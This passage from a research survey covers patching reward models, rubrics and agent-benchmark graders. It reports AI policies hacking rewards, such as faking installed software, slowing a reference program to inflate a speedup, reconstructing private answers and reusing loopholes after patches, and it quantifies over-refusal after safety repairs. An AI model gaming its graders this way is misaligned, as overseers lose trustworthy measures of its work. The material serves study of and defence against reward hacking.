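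The patches did serious harm in one case. With no margin around the demonstrated range and a limit of 1,000 patches, Swimmer's return fell from 342 to 36, which is worse than training without the learned reward. Widening the range by one standard deviation raised it only to 191. Malomgré and Simoens think the patches suppressed the reward in too many states near the edge of the range, leaving the policy with too little learned reward to follow. If the regression test worked as described, no demonstrated state lost any reward, so the damage was to states that the demonstrations happened not to include.

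The width of the patches may have contributed. The experiment allowed widths from 0.5 to 4 for Swimmer and 0.2 to 2.5 for the other robots, although Swimmer's states lie much closer together in latent space. In the researchers' test data, the typical distance from a state to its tenth-nearest neighbour was 0.25 for Swimmer and 1.22 for Ant. Even the narrowest Swimmer patch would therefore cover many neighbouring states.

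Malomgré and Simoens support their choice of latent space by counting how many equal-sized balls it takes to cover 2,000 out-of-range states. Covering three quarters of Ant's states took 192 balls in latent space and 322 in raw observation space, though covering half took fewer balls in raw observation space. This shows that working in latent space can reduce the number of patches needed, but not that the patches have the right reach, because the count doesn't account for any good states inside the balls.

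Patches did have one clear advantage over the range rule. They act only around selected states, so a doubtful rule does less damage. When the range rule was applied at every step, it lowered the return below that of the unpatched reward for every robot except Swimmer.

### Rules that the demonstrations never expressed

Patches can also add requirements. In a second set of experiments, simulated four-legged walkers met oncoming traffic in narrow corridors. The researchers wrote four rules: stay away from walls, stay near the demonstrated route, keep to the right, and keep a distance from other walkers. The demonstrations favoured neither side of the corridor, so keeping to the right was a new requirement.

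The patches changed the reward as intended. Among the states that still earned reward, the share too close to a wall fell from 18.9% to 6.0%. Policies trained with the patches kept to the right 98% of the time and had 0.27 collisions per walker. Policies trained with the same reward model but with the patches switched off kept to the right 50% of the time and had 1.90 collisions per walker, so the patches caused the difference. However, at the strength that brought 96% compliance with the keep-right rule, no training run reached a 50% success rate at the task.

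A correction's reach has to match how an agent moves, as the distance rule shows. At a threshold of 0.35, the rule made almost no difference to collisions. A walker covers about that distance in one decision and has to turn before it can step aside, so the rule applied too late to avoid a collision. At 0.50, the patches removed two thirds of the collisions.

The learned reward model did not receive the distance to other walkers as an input, so a crowded spot and the same spot when empty have the same representation in its latent space. A patch that relies on this space alone must therefore penalize the spot whether or not it is crowded. That would fit the walkers' behavior, since they shifted their whole route away from the end where they tended to bunch up.

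The third setting was harder. Ant earned points for passing checkpoints, and the new rules limited its speed, tilt and hip speed. About 78% of the training states already broke at least one rule.

| Reward | Return | Steps that break a rule |
|---|---|---|
| No patches | 2.89 | 88.4% |
| Patches for all three rules | 5.22 | 80.2% |
| Direct check, all-or-nothing | 0.20 | 1.9% |
| Direct check, graded penalty | 1.72 | 1.6% |

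The direct checks reduced the learned reward at every step where the robot broke a rule or left the demonstrated range. They nearly eliminated violations, but under the all-or-nothing check the robot barely moved. The patches raised the return, but most violations remained. Most runs stopped about halfway through the planned training, so these results are preliminary.

Another test with Ant shows why patches left so many violations. Malomgré and Simoens applied 1,063 patches to the demonstrated states, this time to lower the reward of those that broke a rule. The patches left the reward essentially unchanged in the 3,784 states that satisfied every rule, but noticeably lowered it in only 21.4% of the 22,810 states that broke one. When policies were then trained with the task's own reward included, violations did not fall, making up 78.5% of steps early in training and 82.2% later. The researchers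 attribute this to the patches' limited coverage and to the task reward, which outweighed the reductions and often favoured breaking the rules.

When rules are as quick to check as these, checking them directly is simpler than using patches. The researchers estimate that checking a bound takes less than 0.01 milliseconds, while looking up the patches takes up to 0.5. In the corridors, the direct check also had the lowest collision rate, 0.21 per walker, although patched walkers completed more of the task when collision rates were matched. Patches make more sense when a judgement is slow. Detecting body positions in a camera image took almost six seconds per frame on one processor core, and a person needs minutes or hours to make a judgement. A patch could store such a judgement and reuse it throughout training, but none of the experiments used a slow verifier.

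### How model editing measures reach

Researchers who edit language models have studied the reach of local corrections more systematically. A model editor changes one fact in a trained model, such as a person's native language, without retraining the whole thing. Evaluations separately score whether the model gives the new answer, whether the edit carries over to related questions, and whether unrelated answers stay the same. An edit that carries over poorly resembles an incomplete software fix, while changes to unrelated answers resemble a regression.

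Malomgré and Simoens name GRACE, a model editor introduced in *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022), as the closest precedent for their patches. GRACE also leaves the model frozen. It stores the internal vector that the model computes for a wrongly answered input, together with a radius and a replacement vector. When a later input's vector falls within the radius, GRACE substitutes the replacement. GRACE expands the radius if a nearby new edit has the same answer, and shrinks it if the answer differs so that the two edits don't overlap. Suppression patches all push the reward down, so their only equivalent of the shrinking rule is the regression test.

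Hartvigsen and colleagues found the same trade-off with GRACE's radius. A larger radius helped edits carry over to rephrased questions but interfered more with unrelated inputs. Edits also carried over better when made in the model's middle layers than in its last layer, apparently because even rephrasings of the same question lay too far apart there.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UniEdit*, built a broader test from a public database of facts. Its related questions are harder than rephrasings, and some require combining the edited fact with others. These are the scores out of 100 for the model Llama 3.1 8B:

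| Editor | Edited question | Related questions | Unrelated questions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7 | 51.8 | 100 |
| GRACE | 99.9 | 51.9 | 99.97 |
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 69.0 | 93.5 |
| SERAC | 99.0 | 83.7 | 84.3 |

GRACE fixed almost every edited question and left almost everything else unchanged, but it improved the related questions by only 0.1 points. Its average over the three measures is still 83.9, well above the unedited model's 65.2, so an overall score would hide this failure. SERAC has a separate component that learns from many example edits which questions an edit should affect. It improved the related questions much more, but it also changed more unrelated answers. When Chen and colleagues trained it on only one field of knowledge, its edits carried over much less well, which suggests that a tool can learn how far an edit should reach if it sees enough varied examples.

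More recent editors still face the trade-off. The editor in *ALOE* (2026) kept at least 98% of unrelated answers stable, but its edits carried over to only 22% to 47% of rephrasings. On one of the same models, edits by an older editor called ROME carried over to more rephrasings but kept at most 20% of unrelated answers stable.

A single radius also cannot describe an edit that reaches the wrong cases. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used the editor MEMIT to change facts in the model Qwen2.5 7B. One edit changed the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. On one dataset, the edited model completed 93.4% of such sentences with the new answer, but it also gave that answer for 72.2% of the negated sentences, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The edits often missed the same fact in another form, since the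 model was right only 37.3% of the time when asked whether the new statement was true or false. The negation failure was much rarer on another dataset, at 14.8%, and the model may have handled negation badly before the edit.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, explain why such failures are hard to rule out. Many different models give the new answer to the edited question, and the edit alone does not determine which of them the editor produces. MEMIT, one such editor, changes how a model represents the subject of a fact, so its edits spread mainly to other questions about that subject. After an edit to Llama 3.1 8B, the model rated the new answer above the correct one for 72.9% of other questions about the same subject, up from 2.2%. For the same question about other subjects, the rate rose only from 10.4% to 18.3%.

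A setting such as the learning rate can matter as much as a method's design. Ye, Yang and colleagues lowered one learning rate in MEMIT from 0.5 to 0.01, and this outperformed a version of MEMIT that other researchers had designed to stop edits from spreading in this way. The original setting had fitted the edits just as well, so testing only the edited questions could not have revealed the problem.

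They also found that carry-over improves when a model can reason. They edited a newer model, Qwen3.5 9B, with ROME, then used it as a chatbot and asked it questions that combined the edited fact with another one. Its answers scored 65.8 out of 100 for agreement with the new fact, compared with 6.4 without the edit. In most of its correct answers, the model first stated the edited fact and then worked out what followed from it. MoE-GUIDE computes a reward directly from the state, with no comparable reasoning step, so a patch affects only states close to it in latent space.

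## What further optimization finds after a patch

Developers can find out what a patch missed by attacking the patched reward again, either with a fresh training run or with a direct search for bad outputs that score well. In 2026, several groups re-attacked patched rewards for language models, most of which were learned reward models or rubrics. Almost every re-attack found a new exploit, but the exploits varied widely in how much they gained and how hard they were to find.

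### Penalties written during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a language model on two tasks that a program can't grade: replying to a patient as a counsellor and writing short stories. Each task had a reward model fitted to human preferences. To check whether higher reward meant better work, they also used separate benchmarks. MindEval simulates conversations with patients, which a judge model rates from 1 to 6. EQ-Bench Creative Writing has a judge model rate stories out of 100.

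Training on the reward model alone kept raising its score over the 200 steps, but the benchmark scores peaked and then fell. By the end, about 60% of the counsellor's replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

Their remedy, Dynalize, adds penalties while training continues:

1. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses and their reward-model scores. It looks for bad habits in the responses that scored above the average for their prompt.
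2. If it finds the same habit under at least two prompts, it writes a penalty, which describes the habit so that a judge can check for it in a single response. A second pass discards any penalty that repeats an existing one.
3. A smaller model checks every new response against all the active penalties.
4. The method drops a penalty once none of the sampled responses triggers it.

The reward is then

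r = r_RM − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply)

where r_RM is the reward model's score. Suppose one reply scores 1.4 and another 0.9. If the first reply triggers two penalties and the second none, the first falls to 0.4, and training favours the second.

| Benchmark score | Counselling, best | Counselling, last | Stories, best | Stories, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
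| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Quality still fell slightly towards the end of training with penalties. But the final policy trained with them beat the best policy trained without them on both tasks, so stopping the ordinary training early would not have done as well. The main judge was the model that wrote the penalties, which could have biased the comparison, but two other judges rated the same counselling conversations and found gaps at least as large. The table compares single training runs, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

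The counselling run produced 20 penalties. Five of them, added at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177, concern explanations that the patient did not ask for, such as why a technique works. The policy may have moved to a neighbouring habit each time, as Arbital's argument about nearest unblocked strategies predicts, or the model that writes the penalties may have described one habit in five ways and the check for repeats missed it. Either way, the first penalty did not cover the whole family of unrequested explanations. At the end of training, replies still showed nearly two of the 20 habits on average, compared with more than four without penalties.

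The method is also designed to address a problem only after it appears. Replies that opened with "Okay" became more common, just as they had without penalties, until a penalty explicitly covered them.

### Putting the exploits into the reward model

The penalty run had produced a list of exploits and thousands of responses that showed them, which is what developers would want for a one-off repair. Baldo and colleagues tried such a repair for counselling. They paired good responses, which triggered no penalties and scored in the top quarter on the original reward model, with responses to the same prompts that triggered at least one penalty. They added the resulting 15,000 or so pairs to the original 30,000 or so and retrained the reward model.

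They then trained a new policy on the retrained model. The policy's benchmark score rose and fell much as before while its reward kept climbing, so the patch was an incomplete fix. This was not visible in the reward model's test-set accuracy, which had barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%.

When the researchers ran their penalty method on top of the retrained model, it produced 15 penalties. At least six closely match earlier penalties, including one with an identical title for asking several questions at once, although the researchers describe the 15 as mostly different from the earlier ones. The retrained model therefore seems to have kept rewarding some habits that the new pairs should have taught it to mark down. The old habits may have become rarer, but the researchers do not report how common each one was under the retrained model.

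One of the new habits looks like an overcorrection. Most of the original exploits made replies longer, while the new list includes a penalty for ending a conversation with a word or two and no warmth. If the extra pairs led the reward model to score shorter replies higher, the patch also caused a regression.

The way the researchers chose the pairs may explain part of the failure. Preferred responses had to score highly under the old reward model. They were free of the habits on the list, but they could contain any flaw not yet listed that the old model overrated. Training on such pairs could make the reward model overrate those flaws even more.

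The continual penalties also improved the final policy with the retrained reward model. They required less training, because they didn't involve retraining the reward model or restarting the policy. But they don't produce a repaired reward, because the list of penalties is specific to one policy in one training run and drops penalties for behavior that policy has stopped. Baldo and colleagues' result shows that continual patching can produce a better policy, but they did not train a new policy against the final list, so it is unknown whether the patched reward would work for another one.

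### Rubrics under repeated attack

Rubrics are easier to patch than reward models, because developers can add a line to them. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, automated this for medical questions. A language model writes a clinician's request and a rubric whose criteria carry positive or negative points. An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by all the positive points available. Before the policy trains on a task, the method tests the rubric:

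1. An adversary that can see the rubric writes an answer that meets as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible.
2. The same model writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric.
3. A judge scores both. The rubric passes only if the honest answer leads by at least 0.20.
4. If the rubric fails, the model proposes new criteria. The method keeps a positive criterion only if the honest answer meets it and the exploit doesn't, and a negative one only if the reverse is true.
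5. The adversary attacks the rewritten task and rubric. The method adopts the rewrite only if the exploit's lead has shrunk.

After at most two rounds, the task goes into training, even if the adversary still wins.

During training, the method keeps repairing the rubric using the policy's own answers. If a referee who can't see the rubric prefers an answer that scored clearly lower, the method treats the top-scoring answer as an exploit. In one case, the task was a teaching summary about a collarbone injury in adolescents. The exploit made broad statements and earned all 19 positive points, while a better answer earned 9, for a score of 0.47. The repair added a 6-point criterion requiring a specific consequence of the injury, which only the better answer stated. By the scoring formula, the exploit falls to 19/25, or 0.76, and the better answer rises to 15/25, or 0.60. The exploit still scores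 higher, but its lead shrinks from 0.53 to 0.16.

That case is typical. In a run with a 9-billion-parameter model, the adversary attacked rubrics again after their first patch in training and found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases (84%). This is a poor result if a patch is supposed to prevent further exploits. The equivalent in program repair would be fixing each bug using one failing test and one passing test, then finding that most of the fixes fail on the next input.

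The results look different when measured by the size of the exploits. In the same run, the method rewrote 2,796 tasks before training on them. The exploit's average lead fell from 0.43 to 0.01, and the honest answer led on 33% of the tasks, up from 0.1%. Yet only 22% of the rubrics passed the test, which counts the adversary as the winner unless the honest answer leads by 0.20. The adversary can therefore win most contests while gaining almost nothing.

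Some of this fall was guaranteed, because the method discarded any rewrite that failed to reduce the measured lead. A better check is whether policies trained on the repaired rubrics improved. On HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks written by physicians, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 0.329 before training and 0.424 after training on generated tasks with unrepaired rubrics. Letting the instructions for writing tasks and rubrics evolve, without an adversary, raised the score to 0.506. Adding the adversary and the repairs raised it to 0.533. The repeated attacks therefore helped, but most of the gain beyond 0.424 came from writing better tasks and rubrics.

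The repairs may also have missed the most common fault. Among 12,147 exploits collected across medical, legal, financial and scientific tasks, about a third of the winning answers contained an error that no criterion penalized, and another 29% took advantage of vague wording. Missing requirements accounted for 1% or less, yet 81% of the criteria accepted in the 9-billion-parameter run were requirements. Requiring a specific fact fixes a vague criterion, but an answer can state that fact and still include a dangerous error.

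Most of these patches were incomplete fixes individually, but over the whole series the remaining exploits gained less and the trained policy improved.

### Second searches that found little

The largest drop in successful attacks comes from *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which repaired the policy, a language model, along with its reward model. *ARES* looked for requests that the language model answered harmfully, harmful answers that the reward model scored highly, and cases where both failed together, so that training would reinforce the harm.

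Their attacking model built each request from four parts: a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. It also wrote a harmful answer and a safe one, so the researchers could test the reward model even when the policy refused. Parts that worked became more likely to appear again. Across 4,000 samples, 63.5% exposed a failure.

Liang and colleagues first retrained the reward model on its failures, mixed with general examples of helpful answers and examples of harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. They then trained the policy against the repaired reward model. On HarmBench, a standard safety test, the share of fully safe answers rose from 75% to 95%. When the same two stages used an established safety dataset of 10,800 comparisons instead, the share reached 88%.

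The order of repair matters because a faulty reward model would keep reinforcing the wrong behavior in the policy. The policy reached 86% on HarmBench when the researchers trained it on 3,000 attacks without repairing the reward model, and 91% with only 2,000 samples when they repaired both.

A second round of attacks exposed failures in only 4.3% of attempts. The remaining failures seemed different in kind and involved more complex reasoning or requests on which people might reasonably disagree. This is the closest of these results to a lasting repair. However, the second round drew on the same kinds of topics and tactics as the first, and Liang and colleagues say their method does not cover long conversations or some specialized attacks. They also did not train the policy for much longer on the repaired reward model, which might have exposed faults that the written requests had missed.

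After the repair, the model wrongly refused 10% of harmless requests in a test of over-caution, up from 7%. Without examples of wrongful refusals in the training mixture, the rate was 19%, although another safety score rose from 97% to 99%. A patch can therefore look stronger under attack because it suppresses good behaviour along with bad. Liang and colleagues argue that trying to remove the last 4.3% would have this effect, but they did not test it.

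Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, measured the side effects of a repair more fully. A process reward model scores each step of a piece of reasoning, here the steps of a solution to a maths problem. Developers often average the step scores to grade the whole solution, and this leaves an opening. Suppose a solution has k steps with an average score of r̄. Adding m steps with an average score of ū changes the overall score by

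m / (k + m) × (ū − r̄)

When a solution's score is the average of its step scores, adding high-scoring steps raises it, even if they are only empty checking. For example, adding four steps that average 0.9 to four that average 0.6 raises the score from 0.6 to 0.75. The researchers changed correct solutions so that the final answer was wrong, then searched for edits that still raised the score. On one widely used model, they found 44 such exploits, the largest of which raised the score by 0.294. Grading by the lowest step score instead reduced the number to one, because an added step can't raise the minimum.

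They then trained the model briefly to lower its scores for the exploits they had found. A fresh search found one exploit, which gained 0.0012. On a harder set of problems, the number of exploits found fell from 41 to zero. The searches before and after the repair were not matched, so these results do not establish that the repair was complete. In a stricter experiment, the researchers collected exploits on 53 problems, repaired the model, and attacked it on 54 other problems, using the same procedure before and after the repair.

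| On the 54 held-out problems | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with an exploit | 8 | 2 to 4 |
| Largest gain from an exploit | 0.333 | 0.177 to 0.212 |
| Chance of ranking a correct solution above a wrong one | 0.884 | 0.915 to 0.935 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.342 | up to 0.385 |

The ranges cover three repetitions of the repair. Exploits became rarer, but the worst one kept more than half of its original gain, so the fix was incomplete. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's score and the truth, which is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. It got worse because the repair raised the scores of correct and wrong solutions alike. That regression matters to a developer who accepts any solution scoring above a threshold such as 0.8, but not to one who only picks the best of several solutions.

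The repair worked about equally well whether the researchers trained on random exploits, the strongest exploits or a deliberately varied collection, while training on ordinary solutions alone changed nothing. But every exploit in the repair set was a form of padding, so the experiment can't show whether the repair would help against other kinds.

### When the policy moves to what remains

A patch can also block an exploit as someone described it but leave the underlying mechanism intact. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated systems of rules, 32 of them based on real regulations with later amendments removed. A policy reads the rules and writes a strategy, and a simulator scores the outcome. After each round of training, their method adds a written rule against every successful loophole, and strategies that break any of these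 rules get no reward. Unlike a patch to a reward model, which changes the model's weights, these patches are written sentences.

In five of the systems, the researchers continued for 100 rounds. The best scores mostly came early, but the policy kept finding loopholes until the end. Many later strategies reused earlier mechanisms in wording that complied with the new rules. Liu, Mou and colleagues explain that many rules had targeted the visible form of an exploit. These patches overfitted in much the same way as the program with a special case for the number 2.

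Later strategies often scored low, so their continued discovery is less alarming than it sounds. The training scheme still rewards them because it ranks strategies against others in the same batch. This pushes the policy to find another loophole even when there is little left to gain. Multiplying the negative terms in the scoring by up to 20 delayed the first success but hardly reduced the number of known loopholes the policy found.

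Lawmakers patch rules in a similar sequence. In a simulation of American rules on generic medicines, the first patch matched a 2003 amendment, the next ones matched a 2013 Supreme Court decision, and later ones resembled bills that Congress had not passed by 2026. The model may have learned some of this history before the experiment, so the match doesn't show that every search would follow the same sequence.

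In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tested what happens when a patch blocks only some exploits. They trained a coding model with a reward from a grading program that had three known families of exploit. After about 180 steps, 40% of the model's answers were hacks. They then copied the model and continued training each copy with two of the three families blocked. Sixty steps later, 49% to 61% of answers exploited the remaining family, which accounted for 85% to 91% of all hacks. With nothing blocked, hacking levelled off at about 65%, so blocking two of the three families reduced it only a little.

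The researchers trained another copy of the model on the true reward, which no exploit could satisfy. Hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%. After 80 steps, they restored the original faulty reward, and hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Training on the true reward had reduced hacking without removing the model's ability to recognize hacks. When shown a fixed set of hacks and asked about them, the model identified about as often as before that they failed the task, that the grader would accept them, and why.

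Some of the difference in speed may be because the model had already trained for about 260 steps and was probably better at the tasks in general. A fairer comparison would use a model that had trained for as long on the true reward and had never hacked. Still, the result gives developers a reason to restart from an earlier policy after a patch. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which studied repeated retraining in simulation, found that starting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice, although it limited how far optimization could go.

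Developers may be able to predict which loophole a policy will exploit after a patch. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examined policies trained against language-model judges and found that a pattern's exposure, roughly how often the policy already earns reward with it, predicts which loophole the policy exploits first. In four runs, the researchers blocked one pattern to simulate a patch and recorded a prediction based on exposure before training. Three of the four predictions were right, while predictions based only on how often the judge wrongly accepted each pattern were all wrong. This fits the finding by Shang and colleagues that a wrong reward has little effect if the policy hardly ever produces the output. However, the researchers had to train the policies to use the patterns beforehand, because otherwise no exploitation appeared within 300 steps.

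### Do patches catch up?

These experiments support two readings. The first is that every repaired reward has another exploit, which training will find. The second is that each round of patching leaves less to exploit, so enough rounds produce a reward that is safe to optimize for a useful length of time.

Most of the evidence for the first reading is about the number of exploits. The adversary nearly always beat a patched rubric, and the simulated regulations always had another loophole. But a reward can have many faults that barely matter. When researchers measured the gain from an exploit, it was usually smaller after the repair.

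A fall in the number of exploits, or in their average gain, isn't enough to show that a patch worked either, because training looks for the exploit with the largest gain. Shihab and Afrin show this with a simulated map of 576 faults of known severity. A search found faults and repaired each one almost completely. After it had repaired 82% of them, the worst remaining fault was still 95% as severe as the worst one at the start. At 96% repaired it was 62% as severe, and at 99.8% it was 15%.

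There is also a theoretical reason to expect progress that slows down. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures how far training has moved a policy by a distance d. (It is the square root of a standard measure of the difference between the old and new policies.) If developers train on a fixed reward model, the true reward follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

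where α and β are constants fitted to experiments. The true reward rises at first, and then falls as the β term takes over. Suppose the developers instead stop k times along the way to retrain the reward model on fresh judgements, counting the initial one. Each stretch covers a distance of d/k, and adding up the k stretches gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

so the benefit of retraining is βd log k. With natural logarithms, the second reward model adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. Each round helps less than the one before, and whatever error is already contained in α stays. The calculation assumes that α and β don't change from round to round and that the distances add up, and it can hold only up to some number of rounds. The simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* fit this pattern. Overoptimization diminished over successive rounds but never disappeared,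 and the improvement began to level off after three.

On balance, the second reading fits better, provided that patching continues indefinitely. Repeatedly repairing rubrics produced real gains, and continual penalties did better than no penalties with both the original and the retrained reward model. The evidence against one-off patches is stronger than the evidence against patching in general. Baldo and colleagues gave their reward model a large, well-targeted set of corrections, but one training run was enough to get around them.

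A better test would train the same kind of policy on each successive version of a reward, with the same starting point and number of steps. An independent measure of quality would then show whether quality peaks higher and declines less afterward. Baldo and colleagues did this for one repair. Repeating it for five or six successive repairs would show a trend. At each round, researchers should also record the largest gain an attacker achieves with a fixed budget, and the harm to behaviour that was good before. Otherwise a reward that has become too strict could be mistaken for one that has improved.

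Measuring the time to the next exploit would be equally useful. If successive patches are making the reward function harder to exploit, each new exploit should take longer to find than the last. The figures of 164 and 22 steps measure this time, but for an old exploit and an experienced policy. Nobody has yet published the same figures for a fresh policy over a series of patches.

The attacker's ability also matters. In the experiments with rubrics, process reward models and harmful requests, the attacker's ability stayed roughly constant while the reward kept improving, which favours the second reading. To test Arbital's claim that greater ability adds new options, researchers would have to repair a reward until one model can barely exploit it, then train a much stronger model on it.

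## Patching rewards that are programs

When an AI system learns to write code or operate a computer, its reward often comes from a program, such as a test suite or a script that inspects the finished work. Patching such a grader is literally program repair, except that the tests are now what is being repaired. Developers check the patch by running the grader on submissions that they know it should accept or reject. An exploit that the old grader accepted serves as the failing test, since the new grader should reject it, and an honest solution serves as a passing test.

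A patched grader that gets all of these submissions right can still accept other exploits or reject other honest work. Developers can look for both faults by running more submissions through the grader, without training a new policy first.

### The hacker-fixer loop

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) first measures how many graders need repair. Three leading models tried to pass the graders for 1,968 command-line tasks from five agent benchmarks without doing the tasks. They succeeded on 323 tasks (16%) without seeing the graders' code. A follow-up, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), counts the same 3,632 successful exploits as covering 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%). The two counts probably differ in how they treat tasks that appear in more than one benchmark.

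A single task often had several holes. One task was to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Models passed it by faking the installed software, by faking the running process, or by faking the command that reports the resolutions. A check against any one of these leaves the other two open, so Zhong and colleagues repair each grader repeatedly, with a language model in each of three roles:

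1. The hacker has up to three attempts to earn full reward without doing the task. If all three fail, the loop ends.
2. The fixer reads the exploit and the grader's code, and edits the grader to reject the exploit.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly. If the patched grader accepts its work, the patch stays. Otherwise the loop discards the patch and shows the fixer what went wrong.

The loop runs for up to ten rounds. In most rounds the hacker can read the grader's code, which an agent normally can't. This helps a weak model find faults that a stronger one might find without the code. One grader scored programs by how much faster they ran than a reference program. The hacker slowed the reference down instead, and got a reported speedup of more than 90,000 times. None of 49 attempts without access to the code found this exploit. Fixers also share general repairs between tasks that use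 the same grading software.

Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash and then attacked the repaired graders with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In some attacks it followed exploits published by other people and not used in the loop, and in the rest it had to find its own.

| Share of attempts that passed | KernelBench, before | KernelBench, after | Terminal-Bench, before | Terminal-Bench, after |
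|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published exploits | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Attacker's own exploits | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Honest solutions | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

KernelBench tasks involve writing fast GPU programs and all share one grader, so the KernelBench columns describe the repair of a single program. The Terminal-Bench columns cover 77 tasks with varied graders, which makes them a better guide to what the loop does in general. People discovered all the published Terminal-Bench exploits, and the loop worked less well against these than against exploits that a model devised.

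### Graders that reject honest work

The KernelBench result needed an extra repair. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution. That solution never uses the standard method for loading custom code, although the task's instructions include an example of it. The fixers blocked this method along with the exploits. The reference solution still passed, so the loop kept the patches. The final grader rejected every attack, but it also rejected every honest solution from the two models tested.

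They then showed the fixer one honest solution that the grader had wrongly rejected and asked for the smallest edit that would make the grader accept it. With that edit, the final grader accepted 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest solutions and still rejected every attack. The round 5 grader had looked secure mainly because it rejected nearly everything, and the same relaxation raised the success rate of Gemini's attacks on it from 0% to 61%.

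The loop had briefly corrected itself in round 11, when one fixer tried an honest solution of its own, saw it fail, and narrowed the patch. Later rounds copied the broad version back from other tasks through the shared pool of repairs, which also spread good patches.

A real solver helps, but the share of honest solutions that passed on Terminal-Bench still fell from 76% to 65%. One successful attempt shows only that the patched grader accepts at least one honest solution. In a task about debugging a statistical model, the fixer added a test that compared the program's gradients with the reference gradients. The test rejected programs that faked their results, but it also rejected legitimate programs that had changed the quantity to be minimized.

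Zeng and colleagues therefore made the check stricter. A reviewing model first looks for weakened tests. The patched grader must then accept every honest solution collected so far, and finally a fresh solver attempts the task. In one case, a patched grader accepted all 11 stored solutions but failed the fresh solver's, which needed a file the patch had excluded.

On 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, Claude Opus 5 passed 93.1% of its honest attempts before the repairs and 91.2% after. When the researchers removed all three checks, it passed only 71.2%. Attacks also succeeded somewhat less often without the checks, so a developer who tracked only the attack rate would have preferred the worse grader.

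### Patches that stopped only the original exploit

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when an attacker returns after a patch. Its auditing system, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, list its flaws and write an exploit that runs through the official grading process. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks. A second agent then patched each benchmark, and BenchJack attacked it again.

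| Benchmark | Tasks exploited before the patch | Tasks exploited by a new attack after it |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 100% | 6% |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23% |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% |
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% |

Almost all of the original exploits stopped working, so a developer who reran only those would have concluded that the patches had succeeded. But under the new attacks, the number of exploited tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. These attacks came from an auditor who had studied the grading code, and Wang and colleagues did not test how often ordinary agents would find them.

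Several patches targeted an incidental feature of the exploit. The patch for SkillsBench deleted suspicious files below a certain size, so the next exploit used larger files. The patch overfitted much like a code patch that handles only the input in the failing test.

The average for SWE-bench Pro obscures a similar failure on Python tasks. The new attack worked on 171 of the 266 Python tasks (64%) and on none of the 465 tasks in other programming languages. The patch had removed files that could interfere with the test results, but only from one place, and the Python test software also loaded such files from elsewhere.

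Wang and colleagues then ran three rounds of patching and attack on the four benchmarks that had responded best to patching. By the end, BenchJack could no longer exploit WebArena or OSWorld, and it could exploit less than 10% of the tasks in the other two. The researchers describe this as a drop from near 100%, although AgentBench started at 33%. The result doesn't show that more rounds would have worked on the other six benchmarks, because the researchers chose these four after seeing the first round.

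Wang and colleagues report that the best predictor of whether a patch held was the source of the grader's evidence. Patches tended to last if the agent could not alter the process, user account or container (a sealed-off software environment) that produced the data the grader read. In FrontierSWE, the agent and the grader share a container in which the agent has full privileges, so any protective script that a patch adds depends on software the agent can replace.

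Some smaller features helped once that separation was in place. Fixed scoring rules left no judge model to manipulate. Structured results were harder to forge than printed text that the grader searches for the word "passed". Requiring that the expected tests had run and that none had failed also helped.

Separation is not always enough, though. The patch for MLE-bench moved the private answers out of the agent's reach, but the agent could still reconstruct them from public data, and this second attack succeeded on 74 of 75 tasks.

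### Isolating the grader

Zeng and colleagues tested separation directly. Before any repairs, and without targeting a particular exploit, their software moves grading into a fresh environment and copies over only the files or folders the grader should need. The table gives the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that passed on the 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. The last column covers attackers who could read the grader's code.

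| Grader | Honest attempts | Own exploits | Published exploits | Exploits with code access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Repair loop without isolation | 91.2% | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% |
| Isolation only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Isolation and one repair | 93.8% | 24.5% | 15.4% | 83.3% |
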